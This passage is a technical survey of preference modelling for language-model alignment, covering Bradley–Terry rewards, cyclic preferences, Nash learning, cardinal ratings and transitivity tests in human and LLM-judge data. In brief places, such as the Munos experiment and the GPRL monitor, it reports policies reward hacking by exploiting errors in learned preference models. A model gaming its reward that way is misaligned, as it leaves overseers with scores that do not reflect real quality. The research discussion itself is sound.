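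Voting theorists already knew the solution as a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected votes. It gives probability one to an option that beats every other by majority, such as blue in the example above. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the Nash objective yields a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. When they trained the same model with an algorithm from this family, it produced blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

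Suppose raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 60% of the time. This cycle can arise even if no rater is confused. For example, these rates result if 60% of raters split evenly among the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and the rest choose at random.

Suppose raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 60% of the time. If all pairs are sampled equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset never pairs c with a, the model fits the remaining votes perfectly. It ranks the responses a, b, c, with neighbouring rewards separated by the log-odds of 0.6, which are ln 1.5, or about 0.41. It therefore predicts that a beats c 69% of the time, although raters prefer c 60% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, RLHF would then produce response a 47% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.1.

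The game has a different solution, which is to mix the three responses equally. A policy that always answers a loses 60% of the time to one that always answers c, and each of the other two fixed answers also loses to another at the same rate. Against the equal mixture, every response wins (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 50% of the time, so no opponent has an advantage. Any other mixture can be beaten. For instance, always answering a beats a mixture that contains more b than c.

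| Method | Result for the 60% cycle |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs equally often | Equal rewards for a, b and c |
| Bradley–Terry, c and a never paired | a first, then b, then c, with gaps of 0.41 |
| Expected win rate, μ = 50% a, 30% b, 20% c | c 52%, a 51%, b 47% |
| Game without KL penalty | One third each |

In the third row, c has the highest expected win rate because it beats the most common opponent. If c became the most common, b would score highest, and a policy that kept training against its latest version could go round the cycle indefinitely.

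Equal rewards also don't guarantee an equal mixture. Without a KL penalty, every policy earns the same reward, so a tiny estimation error can decide the outcome. With a penalty, the policy stays at the reference. In a cycle among the three colours, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that RLHF produced green almost every time, while the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often real preferences form cycles.

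Nash learning can favour a different policy from reward maximisation even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give three responses rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and require the policy to produce the first exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that mixes only the first two earns an average reward of 0.73, while one that always gives the third earns 0.69, but the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. A strong KL penalty can create a similar restriction, so there can be reason to prefer one objective to the other even without cyclic preferences.

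### Finding the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues add KL penalties for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique. At each iteration, their algorithm, Nash-MD, forms an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference, multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. It then raises the probability of each response according to how often that response beats the blended opponent. In the idealised version, after T steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The latest policy itself converges, so Nash-MD doesn't need to store and average earlier ones, which would take substantial computing resources for large models.

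The guarantee assumes exact preferences and a policy that can set every response's probability separately. It is also loose at realistic settings. For τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the values in the paper's language-model experiments, the bound is 12.5, which is too large to show much about how close the policy is, so the evidence that the method works on language models has to come from the experiments.

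Munos and colleagues used a dataset of summaries with 92,820 training comparisons. Their preference model reached a peak accuracy of about 78% on held-out human judgements, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained policies in several ways and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, compare the policies' summaries.

| Training method | Wins against initial model | Wins against RLHF |
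|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Nash-MD, blend mostly current policy | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Self-play against current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Training only against initial model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The last row is especially informative because that policy had the same kind of objective as IPO, beating a fixed opponent, subject to a KL penalty. It did worst even against the opponent it trained against. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors in the preference model. Nash-MD's lead over RLHF is weaker evidence, since the two methods used different learned models and different penalties. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish which approach is better.

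### Cheaper ways to represent pairwise preferences

Reading every pair together makes preference models expensive during training. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the cost by giving each response a short list of numbers, an embedding, and computing preferences from pairs of embeddings. In the simplest case the embedding is (v₁, v₂), and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

s(y, y′) = v₁(y)v₂(y′) − v₂(y)v₁(y′).

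Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If v₂ is always 1, the expression becomes v₁(y) − v₁(y′), which is Bradley–Terry with v₁ as the reward. Letting both numbers vary makes cycles possible. If the embeddings of a, b and c are three arrows of length 0.68, spaced 120 degrees apart, then s(a, b), s(b, c) and s(c, a) all equal 0.41, which reproduces the 60% cycle. Embeddings with more dimensions can represent more complicated patterns.

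The network computes an embedding of each response once, and simple arithmetic on the embeddings then gives the preference for every pair. This removes much of the computational objection to pairwise preferences, but turning them into a policy is still a problem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a model to train policies on groups of responses. It adds a monitor that reweights the embedding's components when training drifts, to suppress reward hacking, where a policy scores highly by exploiting errors in the learned model.

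### A Markov chain instead of a game

A worst-case opponent may be too pessimistic a standard for training a model. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, raise this objection and propose repeated revision instead. Let U(x, y) measure how strongly people prefer y to x, where x now stands for the current response. The next response is y with probability proportional to

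π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y)).

Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current state. The trained model is the chain's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends on each response.

Let U(x, y) be the log-odds of preferring y to x. If Bradley–Terry holds, U(x, y) = r(y) − r(x), so the current response x shifts every option's score by the same amount, and the chain reaches the RLHF solution with τ = 1 in a single step. In the 60% cycle with a uniform reference, the chain moves from a to c with probability 47%, moves to b with probability 21%, and stays at a with probability 32%. The other two responses have the same pattern, so the chain eventually spends a third of its time on each of the three, as in the game.

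The speed of convergence depends on how far preferences are from fitting a score. Koriyama and Liang measure this by the largest absolute value of U(x, y) + U(y, z) + U(z, x) over all triples. When U is the log-odds, Bradley–Terry requires this sum to be zero for every triple. In the example, the largest absolute value is 3 ln 1.5, or about 1.2, and each step leaves at most 41% of the previous distance to the stationary distribution.

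They also prove that when preferences depart only slightly from a score, the chain and the game have nearly the same solution. The first update approximately reproduces RLHF, with each response's average preference under the reference as its reward, and the second adds the main correction for cycles. The choice between the two methods therefore matters mostly when preferences are strongly cyclic. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) likewise proposes splitting preferences explicitly into a part that a score can represent and a cyclic part.

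Nash-MD needs samples from a new blend of two models at every stage, which Munos and colleagues approximate by combining the models' predictions one token at a time. The chain needs a sampler that takes the current response into account, but a developer has to build it only once and can also use it to revise answers for individual users. When three raters' different rankings produce a cycle, drawing independently from the equal mixture takes three attempts on average to reach a given rater's favourite, while always moving to the response that most raters prefer to the current one takes two.

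### Estimation error and the missing score

Greater flexibility also makes preferences harder to estimate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers K responses with the same number of votes on each pair, and assumes that a true score exists. A reward model can combine the K − 1 comparisons that involve a response, whereas an unrestricted preference model estimates each pair from that pair's votes alone. The unrestricted model's error bound is larger by a factor of order √K, which leaves more errors for policy training to exploit. However, the result compares upper bounds in a simple setting that favours scores, and the summarisation experiment found slightly higher accuracy for the pairwise model. A network that shares information between pairs can avoid some of the loss of accuracy, but it still doesn't use the assumption that each response has a single score, which helps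 when it is true.

Dropping the score also makes routine tasks harder. Best-of-N sampling has to pick one of N responses, and in the 60% cycle, whichever response it picks loses to another candidate 60% of the time. A developer can rank candidates by their average win rate, but that average is again a score, and it depends on the other candidates. Progress is also harder to measure, because a policy that trains against its own latest version wins about half the time whether or not both are improving.

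A 50% guarantee also does not make the responses good. If every available answer to a medical question is dangerous, the game still has an equilibrium, but the equilibrium policy gives dangerous answers. Bradley–Terry rewards have the same limitation because their zero point is arbitrary. Detecting that every answer is bad requires judging each one against an outside standard.

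## The case for collecting ratings

Ratings can supply the outside standard that comparisons lack, but the main argument for cardinal data is about trade-offs between prompts.

Suppose one user asks how much paracetamol a child can take, and the model's current answer gives a dangerous dose. Another user asks for a thank-you note, and the model's note is good but a little stiff. The KL penalty limits how much training can change the model, so suppose training can improve only one of these answers. Raters score responses from 0 to 10.

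| Prompt | Current answer | Improved answer | Noiseless comparison | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's dose | 1 | 9 | One win | 8 |
| Thank-you note | 7 | 8 | One win | 1 |

The comparisons make the two improvements look equally valuable. If training could also polish a second note, improving style would count as two wins and fixing the dose as one. Judged by the ratings, fixing the dose is worth more unless requests for notes are more than eight times as common.

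Noise in raters' votes doesn't necessarily show how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that raters will be almost unanimous about correcting either an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. If 5% of raters overlook a dosage error while only 1% prefer a stiffly worded note, Bradley–Terry assigns a reward gap of 2.9 to the dosage comparison and 4.6 to the note comparison, even though the dosage error matters more. Training on win probabilities has a similar problem, because a win gets the same reward on every prompt.

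### What comparisons cannot determine

Whitfill and Slocum turn this example into a theorem. They start from a developer's preferences among whole models and assume four properties. The developer can rank any two models, the rankings are transitive and continuous, and mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which one the developer prefers. Under these assumptions there is a reward r such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total

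Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y).

The developer's ranking of models stays the same if we multiply r by a positive constant everywhere or add a constant to all the rewards on one prompt, but it can change if we rescale the rewards on only one prompt. If we divide the dose ratings by 100, the better answer still wins every comparison, but the gain from fixing the dose falls from 8 to 0.08, and polishing the note becomes the better choice. To choose a model, the developer therefore needs reward gaps that are comparable across prompts.

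The theorem is that no algorithm using only noiseless comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the most preferred feasible model. The proof uses two models, one better on the dose and the other better on the note. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the note. Their comparison data are identical however many comparisons they make, so the algorithm must give both the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

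The result depends on a conflict between prompts. If training could produce the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify those responses. Whitfill and Slocum looked for conflicts by tracking 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem doesn't cover comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues propose, and these could show which improvement is larger in this example. Suppose raters rank the four answers, from worst to best, as dangerous dose, stiff note, polished note, correct dose. The gap between the two doses then contains the gap between the two notes, so the improvement in the dose must be larger. This method works only when one gap contains the other.

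### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum obtain comparable gaps by asking about money. A labeller reads two responses, picks the better one, and states the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. The reward model then minimises

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is the amount the labeller would pay to move from y to y′. If a dollar is worth the same to the labeller however much they spend, w equals the difference in reward. With enough data, maximising the fitted reward then selects the most preferred feasible model. This label belongs to a pair of responses, so the argument supports pointwise ratings only if differences between ratings measure the same gaps.

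Five labellers stated how much more one response was worth to them than the other, for more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They didn't pay these amounts. They reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. One labeller valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 more than a response that was only a spreadsheet error code. A more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a chatty one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put the labellers on a common scale.

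A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the comparisons alone. The amounts therefore contain a consistent signal that the comparisons lack. The test cannot show that this signal is importance, because it used the same kind of label for training and evaluation. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry because the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, since Bradley–Terry's logistic curve describes how votes on one pair vary, not how reward gaps vary between pairs.

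### Effects on trained models

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with cardinal DPO (CDPO), which fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to the stated amounts. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. CDPO matched the labeller's choice in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods differed, CDPO matched it 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

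A second experiment fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on labels from an existing reward model. CDPO used the exact reward gaps, while DPO used only their signs. CDPO reached a mean reward 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. These labels had none of the noise of human judgements, so the result shows how much gap sizes help when raters report them perfectly.

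The third experiment used the human data.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on important pairs and worse on stylistic ones, as the theory predicts. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the results changed greatly with the strength of regularisation. In the first row, DPO scored 50% and CDPO 65% with weaker regularisation, but both scored 34% with stronger regularisation. The best evidence that cardinal labels help is the three-prompt experiment, the only one for which Whitfill and Slocum report standard errors.

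### Uses of an absolute score

Willingness to pay measures the gap between two responses, while a rating also measures how good each one is. A developer can therefore keep only training examples that score at least 4 out of 5. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that a trustworthy cut-off is hard to set with purely relative scores. Its reward model assigns a probability to each point on a fixed scale, and annotators' labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" indicate which part of the scale a response belongs in. The labels were useful mainly because they tied scores to levels of quality. Adding them changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points.

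A cut-off is also useful in best-of-N sampling, which can return the least bad of several unacceptable responses. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a small model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. On 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable reviews that passed their reward model's cut-off rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, because with more candidates, a bad one is more likely to get a high score by mistake. Rho and Lee raised the cut-off as the number of candidates grew and generated the candidates in two batches of 16, stopping after the first if a review passed. This reduced the errors to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

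However, their method doesn't need ratings. Raters choose the first response, the second, or neither, and a response's reward is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting both. Suppose 15% choose the first, 5% the second and 80% neither. The rewards are log(15/80) = −1.7 and log(5/80) = −2.8. Both are below zero, the point where raters are as likely to choose a response as to reject both. An ordinary comparison would give only the difference of 1.1. What raters will accept depends on what they expect for each prompt, so a reward of zero doesn't mean the same quality on every prompt.

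Ratings can also measure different qualities separately. In *TaP* (2025), language models score each response for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. A developer can train a reward model on each score and choose the weights later. Suppose one answer gets 5 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and another gets 3 and 5. With equal weights, the second scores higher, 4 to 3.5. If correctness has a weight of 70%, the first scores higher, 4.1 to 3.6.

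Raters can compare qualities separately too. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters chose the better clip overall or marked the pair "both good" or "both bad", then compared the same clips on six qualities. But when one answer is clearer and the other is more correct, which is better overall depends on the size of each difference, which wins and losses don't show.

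### Raters who use the scale differently

The 8-point gain in the dose example is informative only if raters use the scale alike and its steps are even. Raters can differ in how high they score on average and in how much of the scale they use. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, represents both differences with a straight line for each rater,

rating = α · r(x, y) + β,

where β shifts the scores and α stretches them. For 1,394 PRISM participants, who rated responses from 0 to 100, one common line predicted held-out ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced this to 23.7. Pulling each rater's line towards the average, especially when the rater had given few ratings, reduced it to 23.3.

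Most of the gain came from correcting the shift. The correction didn't change how often the model ranked pairs correctly, because an increasing linear function preserves order. Most of the error remained, so differences of this kind explain only a small part of why the reward model mispredicts ratings.

The simplest way to correct for differences in how raters use the scale is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings and perhaps divide by their standard deviation. But a rater with a high average may have seen better responses. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) object in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that standardising ratings this way removes real differences along with differences in scale use. The same objection applies to dividing willingness to pay by each labeller's standard deviation, since one labeller may have received more pairs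 with serious errors.

Benjamin and colleagues instead ask people questions whose true answer is the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle is, and estimate each person's shift and stretch from the replies. For reward data, every rater could score the same few reference responses. The estimates might need updating, though, because over a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisted but only about half of the variation in shift did.

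Even scores on unknown scales contain some information about how items rank. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two reviewers scores which of two items. The strict reviewer would give the better item 0.3 and the worse one 0.2, while the lenient reviewer would give them 0.9 and 0.7. The worse item leads by 0.4 if the strict reviewer scores the better item, and the better item leads by 0.7 if the lenient reviewer scores it. Always choosing the item with the higher score is therefore right half the time.

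*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that choosing the higher-scored item more often when its lead is larger does better than guessing. If the lead is d, choosing that item with probability ½(1 + d/(1 + d)) gives the right answer 53% of the time in this example. The rule beats guessing for any two increasing scales, because whenever one assignment of items to reviewers puts the wrong item ahead, the other puts the right item ahead by more. But either reviewer would have ranked the items correctly after seeing both, so the theorem doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons.

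### Uneven steps and ceilings

Even when everyone uses a scale in the same way, it can mislead if its steps are uneven. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people to place the points of an 11-point life-satisfaction scale along a line. The average response scored 0.17 on an index from 0 (even steps) to 1 (the whole range in a single step). In their reanalysis of 73 published papers, unevenness of about this size could reverse the sign of about a quarter of all estimates, but almost none of the central estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable.

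If ratings of AI responses behave similarly, they will be least reliable for close trade-offs. Moderately uneven steps between ratings wouldn't change the choice between the dose and the note. But suppose one improvement raises an answer from 4 to 6 and another raises an answer from 8 to 9. The second improvement is larger if the step from 8 to 9 is more than twice the size of each step between 4 and 6.

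Ordinal regression avoids assuming even steps. It supposes that a rater perceives quality q plus normally distributed noise and gives a rating above k when the result exceeds a threshold cₖ. If the noise has standard deviation 1,

P(rating > k) = Φ(q − cₖ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training estimates the thresholds, which can differ between raters. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend models of this type because analyses that treat ratings as exact quantities offer no sure way to detect the resulting errors.

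The formula also shows how a ceiling hides improvements. If the four thresholds of a five-point scale are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, raising quality from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the average rating from 2.52 to 3.48, but raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 raises the average only from 4.82 to 4.98. With one rating per response, the responses at 2.5 and 3.5 tie at 5 about 82% of the time. If raters compared responses directly with the same noise, they would prefer the better one in either pair 76% of the time.

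Ordinal regression can correct for the ceiling with enough ratings, but it infers the spacing from how often people give each rating and from an assumed noise curve. Bradley–Terry infers spacing from votes in much the same way, so using this correction removes part of the reason for collecting ratings.

Another remedy is to use ratings only to anchor the scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The comparisons determined the order, and the paintings whose ratings agreed closely fixed the score levels. Two methods of converting the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the anchors.

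### Graded comparisons

Defenders of comparisons can also ask raters how much better one response is. Raters would probably call the corrected dose "much better" and the polished note "slightly better", which is enough to settle the trade-off. They don't need to agree on what a 7 means, and a rater's strictness doesn't affect the difference between two responses because it lowers both equally.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) applies ordinal regression to graded comparisons such as "much better". In a simple model of this kind, the probability of "much better" is σ(Δ − c), where Δ is the reward gap and c is a learned threshold. With c = 2, that probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 4. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu et al., 2025) found that using finer grades and including some ties both improved reward models.

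Weak grades can be unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. "Slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Raters can also disagree about where "much better" begins, so differences in how they stretch the scale remain. The top grade also covers improvements of very different sizes. A rater would give "much better" both to correcting a dose that could kill a child and to replacing an error code with a proper answer about data structures, although they would presumably value the first far more.

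## Do real preferences fit a single scale?

Scoring each response with a single number is reliable only to the extent that people's preferences lie on one scale. This assumption constrains how often raters should prefer one response to another, so their votes can be evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on which of the assumption's conditions the votes violate.

Suppose raters prefer a to b 80% of the time and b to c 70% of the time. The table lists three conditions, from least to most demanding.

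| Condition | Required rate for a over c | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | Every score that ranks each majority favourite higher |
| Strong transitivity | At least 80% | Every score with independent, identically distributed noise |
| Product rule | About 90% | The Bradley–Terry model |

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that weak transitivity is the least demanding condition that guarantees an overall order, possibly with ties. The earlier example with rates of 80%, 80% and 85% satisfies strong transitivity and breaks only the product rule, so scores can fit it with a curve other than the logistic one. The 60% cycle breaks all three conditions.

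### What a cycle in single labels shows

If each pair gets one vote and the South African answers have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 2 and 3, the three votes will form a cycle about 6% of the time, even though the rewards explain the preferences perfectly. The votes will form a cycle 25% of the time if the three responses are equally good and raters choose at random, and 28% of the time under the 60% cycle. The share of cyclic triples therefore barely distinguishes raters with cyclic preferences from raters with no preference.

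Even when a majority of votes decides each pair, three equally good responses still form a cycle a quarter of the time, for any odd number of votes per pair. Repeated labels help because they show how far each pair's preference rate is from 50%. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so an observed rate of 60% is two standard errors above an even split.

### Testing for an order

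Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. With few votes they find none, but that doesn't show that an order exists. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and rejects this assumption only if the votes are clear enough.

For three responses, take the observed rates for a over b, b over c and c over a. If all three are above 50%, or all three below, the votes form a cycle and the test cannot reject. Otherwise it measures how far the votes are from allowing one. With n votes per pair, moving a rate r to 50% costs

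2n · [r log(2r) + (1 − r) log(2 − 2r)].

The statistic is the smaller of two total penalties, one for raising every rate below 50% to 50% and the other for lowering every rate above 50% to 50%. With more than three responses, the test uses the smallest statistic over all triples. A value above about 4.23 supports weak transitivity at the 5% level.

The South African answers have win rates of 73%, 88% and 5% around the loop, with 100 votes per pair. Raising the last rate to 50% reduces twice the log-likelihood by 99, and lowering the other two to 50% reduces it by 87. The statistic is the smaller of these, 87, so the order is clear. If the better response had won only 55 of the 100 votes in each pair, the statistic would be 1.0, and establishing an order at those rates would take about 420 votes per pair.

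The threshold doesn't rise with the number of responses, because every triple has to pass. Toyoda's evidence comes from simulations, in which the test wrongly found an order about 5% of the time in the hardest case. The test also needs the same number of votes on every pair, which ordinary preference datasets don't have.

### Splitting the log-odds

To measure how much a score misses, which a test for an order doesn't do, Okahara and colleagues split each pair's log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part. When the preference rate is known for every pair, a response's score is the average of its log-odds against all the responses, including a zero for itself. The cyclic part is what remains of a pair's log-odds after subtracting the difference between the two scores.

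The earlier rates of 80%, 80% and 85% correspond to log-odds of 1.39 for a over b, 1.39 for b over c and 1.73 for a over c, which give scores of 1.04, 0 and −1.04 for a, b and c. These scores leave 0.35 unexplained on each step of the loop from a to b to c and back to a. Measured by squared size, this cyclic part is 5% of the total, compared with 100% in the 60% cycle.

The cyclic part measures the distance from the product rule. It can be present without a cycle, as in the first example, which has a clear order. The gap of 1.04 is slightly below the 1.10 that fitting Bradley–Terry to the same rates gives, because that fit matches probabilities rather than log-odds.

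### Human votes on language models

Few studies test these conditions on people's judgements of AI responses. The two most direct tests use Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Both tests give each model one score across all prompts, so neither shows whether responses to the same prompt fit a single scale.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, split the log-odds in this way and found a larger cyclic part than sampling noise would produce. Xing concludes that no scalar score can represent the votes. This conclusion is too strong, because Thurstone's model gives each item a single score and still leaves a cyclic part in the log-odds.

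Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that the stronger of two related models tends to win more often than Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Across the dataset, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts, relative to unrelated pairs, which is enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For unrelated models, direct results matched those implied by shared opponents almost exactly on average.

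A score can still be compatible with this result if its noise is not independent. Two versions of a model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so whatever sways a voter towards one also favours the other, and the vote depends on their few differences. Correlated noise can also violate strong transitivity. Suppose two versions of one model have scores of 0.55 and 0.05, and an unrelated model has a score of 0. With the factor of 1.37, the better version beats the other version 66% of the time but beats the weaker, unrelated model only 63% of the time.

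Bakshi and colleagues found that the practical effect on Arena's ranking was small. Correcting for related language models barely changed the order, and statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than ordinary scores. They hypothesize that the effect could be larger in reward modelling, which often compares two responses from the same model.

Older work on search results provides some evidence about individual items. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined several workers' judgements of each pair of documents. When workers had to pick a winner, over 90% of triples were transitive, compared with 75% for random answers. When they could declare a tie, the figure was 75%, compared with 48% for random answers. Most of the intransitive triples came from ties. When a document tied with two others, those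 two tied with each other only 32% of the time. This is compatible with a single scale, because two differences too small to notice can add up to one that people do notice.

### Language-model judges

Researchers have tested LLM judges (language models prompted to compare responses) much more, because these judges can compare every pair cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare three responses to the same instruction in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 4–8% of instructions, most often when the three models that wrote the responses were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on 21–23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions.

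In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but tested only LLM judges for cycles. They asked each judge about every pair three times and took the majority verdict. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They treat a triple as untestable if the middle answer wins or loses both of its comparisons. If their rates exclude such triples, random verdicts would produce a cycle rate of 50%, rather than the 25% expected across all triples.

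The share of prompts with a cycle also depends on how many responses each prompt has. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used eight summaries of each document and found at least one cycle in 33–50% of documents, depending on the judge. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if each triple independently had a 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. But the cycles in this study were concentrated in a few documents. For one judge, 30% of the triples in the worst document were cyclic.

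Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, went beyond counting cycles. They had seven language models repeatedly compare every pair of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. For each triple, they measured how far the rate at which a model chose the top item over the bottom one fell below what strong transitivity requires. To estimate how large a shortfall noise alone would cause, they fitted the increasing curve that best predicts win probability from the gap between two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

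The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. It remained larger when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed, so wording and order did not explain the difference. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. A single ordering with independent noise therefore fails to fit the preferences in nearly every case, though sometimes by very little.

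Chawla and colleagues propose that each model behaves as if it drew from several orderings, each consistent in itself. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one. Such a mixture need not reflect different values. When ranking cities by population, which has only one correct answer, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate several orderings from one ordering with correlated noise. Correlated noise is the explanation that fits related models in Chatbot Arena.

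Simpler choices produce few violations. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) had ten Llama models choose between gambles in which larger prizes came with lower chances of winning. It tested two forms of transitivity and found substantial evidence of a violation in 11 of 600 tests. Only one of the 11 was a violation of weak transitivity.

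### Cycles from consistent people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If raters split evenly among the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

Disagreement between raters can explain cycles only up to a certain strength. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the three rates add up to at most 200% across any population of consistent raters. The example above reaches this limit. If each rate were 80%, the total would be 240%, so some raters would have to be inconsistent. This limit is the other form of transitivity that Song and colleagues tested. Preferences can exceed it even when weak transitivity holds, for example if raters prefer a to b and b to c 90% of the time but split evenly between a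 and c.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, a reward function can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of the possible divisions of a population among those rankings produce a cycle. If at least three labelers rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as n grows.

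The last result holds when all rankings are equally likely, or when labelers build their rankings by Luce's rule, choosing the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on. But Luce's rule implies the Bradley–Terry model for pairs, so a single score fits the wider population's preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because the number of labelers stays fixed while the number of responses grows. If those labelers are the only people whose preferences matter, no reward can represent their majorities. If they are a sample of a larger public, the cycles are sampling error, and asking more people would remove them unless some responses were exactly tied.

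There can also be a best response even when other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that in a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, although the win rates did not fit a total order.

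### Are cycles errors?

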